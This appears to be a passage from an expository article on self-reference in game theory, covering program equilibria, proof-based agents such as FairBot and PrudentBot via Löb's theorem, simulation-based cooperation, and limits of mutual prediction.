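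The game theorist Nigel Howard arranged the players' rules, rather than their moves, in a hierarchy. At the lowest level, Ana and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect. At the next level, Ben chooses one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Ana, or do the opposite of Ana. One level higher, Ana chooses how to respond to each of these rules.

Suppose Ana cooperates if Ben imitates her and defects if he uses any other rule. If Ben imitates her, both cooperate and get 2. If he changes his rule, Ana defects and he gets at most 1. If she defects while he is imitating her, he defects too, and she gets 1. Neither can gain by changing, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium at this level. Howard found an equilibrium with the same payoffs at every higher level.

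As with Tarski's languages, each rule responds only to rules on lower levels, so none has to respond to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the players would decide which level to play at and which of them would be the imitator. Gauthier's proposal is especially hard to fit into such a hierarchy because two constrained maximizers have the same disposition and respond to it in each other, so neither can be on a higher level.

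### Choosing a solution or revising the definition

We could instead keep the circular rule and stipulate which solution counts. Two conditional cooperators both defect if we start from "nobody cooperates", as with the rules for helping, but both cooperate if we start from "everybody cooperates". Gauthier could say that he means the second solution.

A stipulation like this can make a definition unambiguous, but it needs a justification. It also doesn't help with a contrarian and its copy, because their case has no solution to choose.

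In *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993), the philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out a way to make sense of circular definitions without choosing a solution. Their *revision theory* treats such a definition as a rule for improving a guess about who belongs to a class, rather than as a direct test of membership. We guess who the members are, apply the definition using that guess to get a new list of members, and then do the same with the new list.

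For the club of agents that cooperate with their own copies, two different first guesses give these results.

| First guess | After one revision | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | cooperator, contrarian | cooperator | cooperator, contrarian |
| everybody | cooperator, conditional cooperator | cooperator, conditional cooperator, contrarian | cooperator, conditional cooperator |

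From the first revision on, the unconditional cooperator is in the club and the unconditional defector is out, whatever we first guessed. The conditional cooperator stays wherever the first guess put it, and the contrarian goes in and out forever. Unlike the process Kripke used for truth, revision can withdraw earlier verdicts, so it can handle rules that reverse an answer.

Traditionally, a good definition lets us replace the defined word with its definition everywhere. Gupta and Belnap drop this requirement but keep another, that a definition must not imply anything new about matters we could already describe without the word. Their theory explains how a circular definition can be meaningful even if it leaves some cases unsettled. But a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to choose a move, and she can't work out which one to make just from knowing that her membership in the class depends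 on a first guess or will never stop changing.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The text of a program can serve as Campbell's observable feature, and unlike a badge, a defector can't fake it, because any program with exactly the same text as a cooperator is that same program. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 used this idea to design programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. As LaVictoire et al. (2014) explain, the early versions relied on *quining*, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own text.

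Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) used the same idea in a general theory of *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two programs have the same text and defects otherwise.

If Ana and Ben both submit this program, they both cooperate and get 2. If Ben submits anything else, the texts differ and Ana's program defects, so he gets at most 1. This isn't circular, because each program's move depends on the other's text, not on what the other does. The programs also contain no loops and don't run each other, so they always finish.

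Tennenholtz extends this to games with any number of players. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because Ana gets at least 1 by defecting and no more than 1 if Ben defects. The theorem covers every set of average payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomising. If such a set gives every player at least their threat point, some program equilibrium produces it. Each program in the equilibrium contains the planned moves and a punishment for each player. If one player submits a different text, the others' programs carry out that player's punishment.

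The theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate in a single round, but not that they will. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are programs that make Ana always cooperate while Ben cooperates only half the time. Ana then averages 1 and Ben 2.5, but she cannot do better by changing her program, because Ben's program would then defect. Exact matching determines what each pair of programs does, but the players still have to coordinate on which program to submit.

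They also have to agree on its exact wording. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that a program of this kind, which he calls CliqueBot, defects against a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another programming language. If Ben accidentally adds a space to his copy, both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Programs that prove or simulate what their opponents will do can be less sensitive to wording.

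Another way to make small differences matter less is to replace the texts with numbers. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player chooses a number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with their own number plus γ times the other player's number, where γ measures how strongly the players respond to each other. Small differences in the numbers cause only small differences in behaviour.

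Suppose both players begin by cooperating half the time. With the payoffs above, Ana loses 1 point per unit of any small increase in her own probability of cooperating, and gains 2 per unit of any small increase in Ben's. If she raises her probability, his rises γ times as much, so she gains overall if 2γ is greater than 1, which means γ must be above 1/2. This agrees with the general threshold that Todorov and colleagues prove. The calculation shows only in which direction selfish players will begin to adjust their probabilities. Whether cooperation is stable once they reach it requires a separate test.

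### Contracts that refer to one another

Economists face the same problem with contracts. Suppose two firms each promise to charge a high price if the other does, and a low price otherwise. Both firms could charge high prices or both could charge low prices, and either outcome would fit the promises. Other contracts contradict each other, as when two economists in the same department each demand a guarantee that they will earn more than anyone else there. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) uses these examples to show that contracts that depend on other people's actions may not determine what anyone has to do.

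Peters and Szentes also discuss tax agreements between states. State A wants to exempt residents of state B from its taxes, but only if B has a "reciprocal" law. Defining a reciprocal law as one that exempts residents of any state with a reciprocal law is circular. We could add the word "reciprocal" to the language of contracts and declare that two states with reciprocal laws exempt each other. They reject this solution because it chooses the available contracts to get the desired outcome. It also needs new special words whenever the situation becomes more complicated.

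Their own solution uses a formal language that can express statements of arithmetic. Every text in the language has a unique number, its *Gödel code*. A contract is a rule that takes the code of the other player's contract and returns an action. Since every contract has a code, the contracts together always determine what each player may do.

Now Ana wants a contract that cooperates only with its own copies. She could write "cooperate if the other contract's code is 42, and defect otherwise." But that contract's own code probably isn't 42, and changing the number in the contract changes its code too.

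She can avoid this by starting with a template that has a blank, marked x:

*Cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text you get by putting x into the blank in text number x. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose the template's code is 17, and Ana replaces x with 17. Her contract then requires her to cooperate if the other contract has the code of the text you get by replacing x with 17 in text number 17. Text number 17 is the template, so the resulting text is Ana's own contract. The contract therefore refers to its own code without having to contain it, and Ana cooperates only with someone whose contract is a copy of hers.

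Putting the template's own number into the template is a diagonal step like the one that made H impossible, but here it produces a contract with a definite meaning. With several templates and several blanks, players can also write contracts that refer to each other but require different actions.

Peters and Szentes prove that, when everyone knows the payoffs and nobody randomises, such contracts can support an outcome if and only if each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. Nobody has to accept less, because anyone can offer a contract that leaves their own actions unrestricted. Peters and Szentes note that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't rule out equilibria in which someone gets less. Celik and Peters say in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that several other papers avoid the infinite regress by restricting which contracts the players may use.

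Contracts can do less when players have private information. The published version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) shows that the players then generally cannot reach every outcome that a central planner could arrange.

The formal language also allows conditions that don't depend on exact wording. A contract can require cooperation "if the other contract describes the same rule as this one", where "this one" names a particular contract, even if the two are worded differently. No computer program can apply this test in every case, because no program can always tell whether two programs compute the same thing. Such a contract always requires a definite action, but a judge may be unable to work out which one. The contracts in the 2009 proof avoid this problem because they only compare codes, which a computer can do.

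## Can two agents settle by proof or simulation whether they will cooperate?

Two conditional cooperators, each doing whatever the other does, can consistently both cooperate or both defect, and their rules don't determine which. A program that follows such a rule needs a way to find out what its opponent will do. It can search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or it can run the opponent's program and copy the result. This replaces the question "will the opponent cooperate?" with the narrower question "is there a proof that it will?" or "does its program return 'cooperate' when run?" When both programs use the same procedure, the narrower question has only one consistent answer.

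### FairBot and the apparent regress

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies *FairBot*, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. As in other program games, each program can read the other's text. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since every program has a Gödel code, a statement about what a program does is also a statement about numbers, and PA can often prove it.

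Simple opponents cause no difficulty. *CooperateBot* always cooperates, and PA easily proves this, so FairBot cooperates with it. *DefectBot* always defects, so if PA proves only true statements, it cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot defects.

Suppose Ana and Ben both submit FairBot. Ana's program cooperates only if PA proves that Ben's does, and Ben's cooperates only if PA proves that Ana's does. Proving that Ben's program cooperates therefore seems to require proving that there is a proof that Ana's does, and so on without end. Neither program has an instruction to cooperate first, so it looks as if PA will never prove that either one cooperates, and both will defect.

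Both programs in this match cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of the match. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

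### Löb's theorem

Let ⊢ P mean that PA proves P. Let □P be the sentence of arithmetic that asserts the same thing, which PA can use inside its own proofs. *Löb's theorem* says:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", it also proves P. PA can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it proves anyway, even though we believe that whatever PA proves is true. This also makes the theorem an obstacle for agents that try to trust their own reasoning.

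The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P, because PA can check any particular proof.
- ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
- ⊢ □P → □□P, because PA can also prove that it can check its own proofs.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The method that let Ana's contract refer to its own code also produces a sentence Ψ with

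⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).

So Ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now assume that ⊢ □P → P.

1. ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → P), by the choice of Ψ.
2. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), by the first two facts applied to line 1.
3. ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), by the second fact again.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □P, because □Ψ implies □□Ψ.
5. ⊢ □Ψ → P, because we assumed that □P implies P.
6. ⊢ Ψ, because line 5 is the condition to which Ψ is equivalent.
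7. ⊢ □Ψ, because PA can check the proof of Ψ that we have just found.
8. ⊢ P, from lines 5 and 7.

The sentence Ψ is as circular as the liar sentence. If we replaced "provable" with "true" throughout, the assumption would become "if P is true, then P", which holds for every P, and the same steps would prove any statement. This is Curry's paradox. Using "provable" avoids the paradox because PA doesn't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P.

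### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that Ana's program cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ana's. PA can read off from the two programs that

⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B.

A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B. Each program would then find the proof it was looking for and cooperate. Hence

⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B),

and by Löb's theorem ⊢ A and B. PA proves that both programs cooperate, so both find a proof and do so. The argument avoids the regress because it doesn't begin with either program's move. It needs only the fact that a proof of cooperation would make both programs cooperate.

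No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation. The equations for two conditional cooperators, x = y and y = x, had two solutions, but only one remains when "cooperates" is replaced with "provably cooperates". Barasz and colleagues show that the definitions of any two *modal agents* also determine exactly how they treat each other. Modal agents are programs whose moves depend only on what PA or a similar system can prove about their opponents' behaviour.

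FairBot is also *unexploitable*: it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only when it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if PA proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, Ben gets at most 2 against Ana's FairBot if his program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium, and unlike exact-copy programs, they still cooperate if Ben rewrites his in another programming language.

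Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as both systems prove everything that some suitable weaker system proves. For example, one FairBot could use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could use PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, even though their proof systems contradict each other.

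Using a system with a false axiom is dangerous, however. Suppose Ana's FairBot uses the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and Ben submits a program that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. PA is consistent, so Ben's program defects. But Ana's system proves that Ben's program cooperates, so her program cooperates and she gets 0. FairBot's safety therefore depends on the truth of what its system proves, which the system cannot guarantee.

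### PrudentBot

Against CooperateBot, FairBot gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and illustrate it with a facetious example. A person with a cold decides whether to go out and infect people, while the virus "decides" whether to mutate into something worse. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

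Their improved program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates if and only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot,
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes the second test, but only because of the extra axiom. It defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. To rule out such a proof, we need to know that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Levine points out that this theorem is a special case of Löb's, where P is a contradiction.

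Once FairBot passes this test, PrudentBot cooperates with it if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates. The argument for two FairBots then applies, and both programs cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

The second test is about how the opponent treats a third program, and Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs some test like this to do what PrudentBot does. If PA proves that a program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with that program, and it proves the same about CooperateBot. A modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it therefore cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. Tests involving third parties could lead to a new regress, so each modal agent may refer only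 to simpler agents. Barasz and colleagues compare this level restriction to Russell's theory of types.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible one. Whatever program Ana submits, Ben could submit one that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Limiting the players to modal agents does not help much, because if two modal agents ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

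### Searching for a limited time

Nobody could run FairBot as defined, because before defecting it has to establish that no proof exists, and there are infinitely many proofs to check. Critch therefore limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the resulting program with its mirror image. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls the two programs DupocBot and CupodBot.

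- *DupocBot* ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.
- *CupodBot* ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

The limit on proof length can change the outcome. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects is too long. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot is never exploited and CupodBot never exploits anyone.

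With large search limits, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot sounds like the friendlier program. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what would happen when two DupocBots met, and around 95% expected both searches to reach their limits without finding a proof.

These results follow from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all large k, then for every k above some threshold, p(k) is true and has a proof of at most k characters. For two DupocBots, let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate when each has budget k. A proof of p(k) within that budget would make both cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds. The same reasoning applies to two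 CupodBots, with defection in place of cooperation.

The proof fits within the budget even though a larger budget changes the programs that the proof is about. One general statement covers all large budgets, and its proof has a fixed length. A proof for a particular budget k only adds a few lines that insert its value. Critch shows that this at most roughly doubles the length, apart from the digits of k. If the general proof took a million characters, for example, the proof for k = 10,000,000 would need at most about two million, including 24 binary digits for k.

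Nobody has yet calculated the threshold for a specific proof system, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Searching through all texts in alphabetical order would also take time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the designers make each program try the right proof first, both programs stop almost immediately.

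Critch proves that two programs cooperate, even if they are written differently and have unequal budgets, as long as both budgets are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a suitably short proof that the other cooperates. Another variant cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Critch and colleagues show that this variant cooperates with a copy of itself and with DupocBot.

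Experts can also overlook self-fulfilling proofs. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they say it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large budget it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Finding that proof would therefore make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

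### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that when DupocBot meets CupodBot and both have large budgets, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that in their proof system this happens whenever the two programs have equal budgets, whatever the size. They checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

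DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Each search either succeeds or fails, which gives four cases.

| DupocBot finds its proof? | CupodBot finds its proof? | DupocBot | CupodBot | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | cooperates | defects | no, both proofs would prove something false |
| yes | no | cooperates | cooperates | no, by symmetry |
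| no | yes | defects | defects | no, by symmetry |
| no | no | defects | cooperates | yes |

The symmetry comes from exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in the two programs, including in the statements they try to prove. This swaps the two programs and turns "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". If the exchange turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length, the two searches must either both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, so both fail and each program makes its default move. If Ana submits DupocBot and Ben submits CupodBot, Ana gets 3 and Ben gets 0.

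Critch and colleagues had considered this argument and found a gap in it. Exchanging the words in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, where statements about cooperation might have shorter proofs than statements about defection. Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by designing a system that treats the two moves alike. They add two names to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The axioms of PA don't mention the names, so exchanging the names in a valid proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

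They also had to change how sentences refer to programs. If a sentence referred to DupocBot by its Gödel code, swapping the names of the moves would not change the code, so the sentence would still be about DupocBot. In their system, the expression for DupocBot contains the names of the moves, so swapping them gives an expression for CupodBot.

The same exchange turns a match between two DupocBots into one between two CupodBots and reverses both moves. Two DupocBots with large budgets cooperate, so two CupodBots with large budgets must defect.

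| | Budget too small for any proof | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Two DupocBots** | both defect | both cooperate |
| **Two CupodBots** | both cooperate | both defect |
| **DupocBot and CupodBot** | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |

Critch and colleagues interpret the second row as a warning to institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. If they open their records to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and then both will defect.

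The argument from symmetry fails in a proof system that favours one of the two moves, so it no longer rules out the middle rows of the table of four cases. For example, both programs would cooperate if DupocBot found a short proof that CupodBot's search fails and CupodBot found no proof. So the outcome may depend on details of the proof system that have nothing to do with the game.

### Proving that a search fails

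The contrarian, which did the opposite of what its opponent did, had no consistent move against its own copy, but a contrarian that relies on proofs does. Suppose it cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise defects. If there were such a proof about its own copy, both copies would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So no proof of at most k characters shows that the copy defects, and for that reason both copies do defect.

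Duclaux and colleagues use a program like this to show that proving that a search failed can take more than the search's own budget. Restricting the evidence to short proofs therefore removes the contradiction, but it also prevents programs from acting on some true statements about each other.

This limitation matters for PrudentBot, whose second test often requires a proof that some search fails. Without budgets, PrudentBot can use the stronger system PA+1 for this. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that uses one system and the same budget k for both tests. Two such PrudentBots can cooperate only if the system can prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of about k symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can always prove this by checking every short proof, but that takes far more than k symbols. Nobody knows whether a proof of about k symbols exists. If it doesn't, the two PrudentBots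 defect. In a table of twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings and show that the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for limited searches "with the right parameters". That leaves open whether giving the second test a higher search limit than the first would restore cooperation between PrudentBots.

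### Simulating the opponent

A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent's program. If both programs do only this, Ana's runs Ben's, which runs Ana's, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to stop this regress. Cooper and colleagues describe his program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and makes the same move.

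Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.1. Let E be the expected number of simulations, one inside another. With probability 0.9 Ana's program starts a simulation, and the simulated program is then in the same position that hers was in. Therefore

E = 0.9 × (1 + E), which gives E = 9.

The probability of reaching 50 simulations is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the probability that the chain never ends is zero. The innermost program cooperates outright, so the program that simulated it also cooperates, and so on back to the start. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate.

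If x and y are the probabilities that Ana's and Ben's programs cooperate, then x = 0.1 + 0.9y and y = 0.1 + 0.9x. The only solution is x = y = 1, so the 10% chance of cooperating outright rules out mutual defection. If the programs instead had a 10% chance of defecting outright, the only solution would be mutual defection. If a contrarian with a 10% chance of cooperating outright played against its copy, then x = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − x), so it would cooperate about 53% of the time.

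Ben can't gain by submitting a different program. If his program cooperates with probability y, Ana's cooperates with probability x = 0.1 + 0.9y. His average payoff is 1 + 2x − y, which equals 1.2 + 0.8y. This is highest, at 2, when his program always cooperates. If he submits DefectBot, he gets 1.2.

But Ana's program, unlike DupocBot, can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten, so she averages 0.9, while DupocBot would have earned her 1. In return, her program needs no proof system and works on opponents whose behaviour is hard to prove anything about, such as a large neural network, an example given by Cooper and colleagues. DupocBot would defect against a cooperative program that was too complex to analyse, which Critch and colleagues see as an incentive to write programs that others can understand.

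In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld compares proof-based and simulation-based programs and shows that each type forms a cooperative equilibrium with its own type. We can't infer from these results alone what happens when Ana submits one type and Ben submits the other.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

A single simulation is only one sample of what a randomising opponent might do. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Ana has $3 and can keep it or send it to Ben. If she sends it, it doubles to $6. Ben can then be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2, or greedy, keeping all $6.

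Suppose Ben's program is greedy a quarter of the time, and Ana's program simulates it once and sends the money if the simulated program is fair. Her program sends the money three times in four. Ben averages $3 when it does, so he averages $2.25 overall, more than the $2 he would get by always being fair. If her program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, it sends the money 9 times in 16. Ben's overall average falls to about $1.69, so he would do better by always being fair. The second simulation is safe here because Ben's program can be fair without simulating hers.

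With three players, extra simulations can prevent the programs from ever finishing. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. The probability s that a given player's program ever stops is the smaller solution of s = 0.1 + 0.9s², which is 1/9, so the program has an 8/9 chance of never making a move.

A program could instead simulate one of the other programs at random, which is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. But this method fails in games where a player has to punish the right person. If Ana's program simulates Ben's program and sees it defect, Ben's program may only have been punishing Cleo's.

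To solve this, Cooper and colleagues have each program first draw a random "time step". It then supplies the programs it simulates with random numbers that put them on earlier steps. A program on the first step acts without simulating any others, so the simulations must end. The random draw also determines which level each player is on, which Howard's hierarchy of rules left open. A simulated program has no information about how many later steps there are, so it can't detect that it is being simulated.

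If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than their threat point. The programs always finish, but when ε is small, their average running time is finite only if they store earlier results.

Without shared random numbers, the same holds for payoffs the players can reach by choosing independently, but only in some games. These include games like this Prisoner's Dilemma, where each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves. Other games have outcomes that simulation can't sustain, as Cooper and colleagues show with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, that pirate gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case all three get 9.

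Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the others' programs can detect this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire a lawyer at most 9 times in 16. Even at that rate, the first pirate averages about 11.2 when he defects and 9.4 when he cooperates. His overall average is 10.75, which is more than he would get by always cooperating.

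Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation among these pirates, if we exclude programs that punish others by running forever. Each program effectively acts at a time step set by the length of its longest chain of simulations, and the others can detect what it does on that step only from later steps. A program can therefore lower its risk of detection by defecting only on late steps. Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can sustain full cooperation here, because if the first pirate changes his program, both of the others' programs detect the changed text and hire the lawyer together.

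## Can an agent predict every agent in a class to which it belongs?

A program designed to cooperate gains if its opponent can predict it, but in other games players gain by being unpredictable. In *Matching Pennies*, for example, Ana and Ben each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Ana wins a dollar if their choices match, and Ben wins it if they differ.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a program choose heads or tails for them. Ana's program aims to match Ben's choice, and Ben's aims to differ from hers. Each program can read the other's code, and neither uses random numbers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that the programs cannot both predict each other. If Ana's program plays heads, Ben's predicts this and plays tails. But Ana's program predicts that too, so it plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. The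 same reasoning rules out tails.

If each program instead tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever makes a move. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing against them.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A predictor can fail even against an opponent that has no goals of its own. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable sequence.

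In a simple version of his construction, the predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability that the next digit is 1. We build the sequence by running the predictor on the digits so far. If it gives a probability above 1/2, we write 0, and otherwise we write 1. For example, suppose the predictor uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides the result by the number of digits so far plus two.

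| Digits so far | Predicted probability of a 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The digits alternate forever, but the predictor never learns this pattern. A better predictor would, but the same construction gives a different sequence that the better predictor fails to learn.

This is a diagonal argument, since each digit is the opposite of the one predicted for its place. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, applies the construction to players. For any rule that forecasts an opponent's next move, some opponent always makes the move to which the rule assigns the lower probability, so the forecast probability is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

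### Scriven's contrary agent

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that people could be unpredictable even if their choices were fully determined. Suppose Ana secretly predicts what Ben will do, and Ben wants to prove her wrong. If he has the same information and computing power as her, he can repeat her calculation to find out what she predicted, then do something else.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed Ana and Ben could both have enough time. If Ben has ten minutes, we can give Ana long enough to work out what he will do, and if Ana has ten minutes, we can give Ben long enough to repeat her calculation. But it doesn't follow that both can have enough time at once. If Ana's calculation takes eleven minutes and Ben has to act after ten, he can't finish repeating it, and she can predict what he does when he runs out of time.

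This suggests a level restriction, under which a predictor should cover only agents with fewer resources than it has. For example, a program with a large enough budget can predict every program that stops within a thousand steps, by running it. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reveals whether an ordinary program will ever stop, can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict other machines that have a halting oracle.

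The restriction doesn't help when two equals play each other, because each would need more resources than the other. If both apply it anyway, each has to assume that the other is simpler. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives an example in which each player believes that the other plays heads with the same unknown probability in every round. Each estimates this probability from past rounds and chooses a move in response. Their choices therefore depend on past rounds, so neither plays with the constant probability the other assumes. Nachbar compares them to players who are each certain of being the more sophisticated one.

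### A grain of truth

A player can learn from experience instead of working out an opponent's move from its code. Suppose Ana and Ben play the same game forever. Each begins by assigning probabilities to the other's possible strategies and updates them after each round by the rules of probability. Each plays a best response, which is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

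Even a small initial probability can be enough. Suppose Ana gives a 1% probability to Ben's strategy being "always heads" and 99% to his tossing a fair coin. If Ben always plays heads, then after ten rounds she gives "always heads" a probability of about 91%. If that probability had started at zero, it would have stayed zero.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The players must know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, and their beliefs must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the other players use.

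It is hard to make sure that each player's beliefs allow for the other's actual strategy. Ana's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about Ben, so Ben's beliefs have to allow for that strategy, and Ana's have to allow for Ben's best response to his beliefs about her. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

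Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding a missing best response to the class changes the other player's beliefs. That player's best response may then be a strategy that is also missing. We need a class that is a fixed point of this process, so that no more strategies have to be added.

A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium is a solution, but it is too small to be interesting because each player already knows what the other will do. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no player's beliefs can give every strategy a positive probability. Nachbar's example of a contrary opponent also shows that no player could learn to predict them all.

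### Grim-trigger strategies

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in which this is possible, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A *grim-trigger* strategy cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. Let g₅ be the version that follows this rule for five rounds and then defects regardless, and let g∞ be the version that never defects first. The class contains g∞ and a strategy like g₅ for each whole number of rounds, including zero.

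Suppose Ana thinks Ben is using some strategy from this class. Once either of them has defected, she expects him to defect forever, so she should too. Before that, she only has to decide when to first defect, and for each round she could choose, the class contains a strategy that first defects in that round. Her best response is therefore always in the class.

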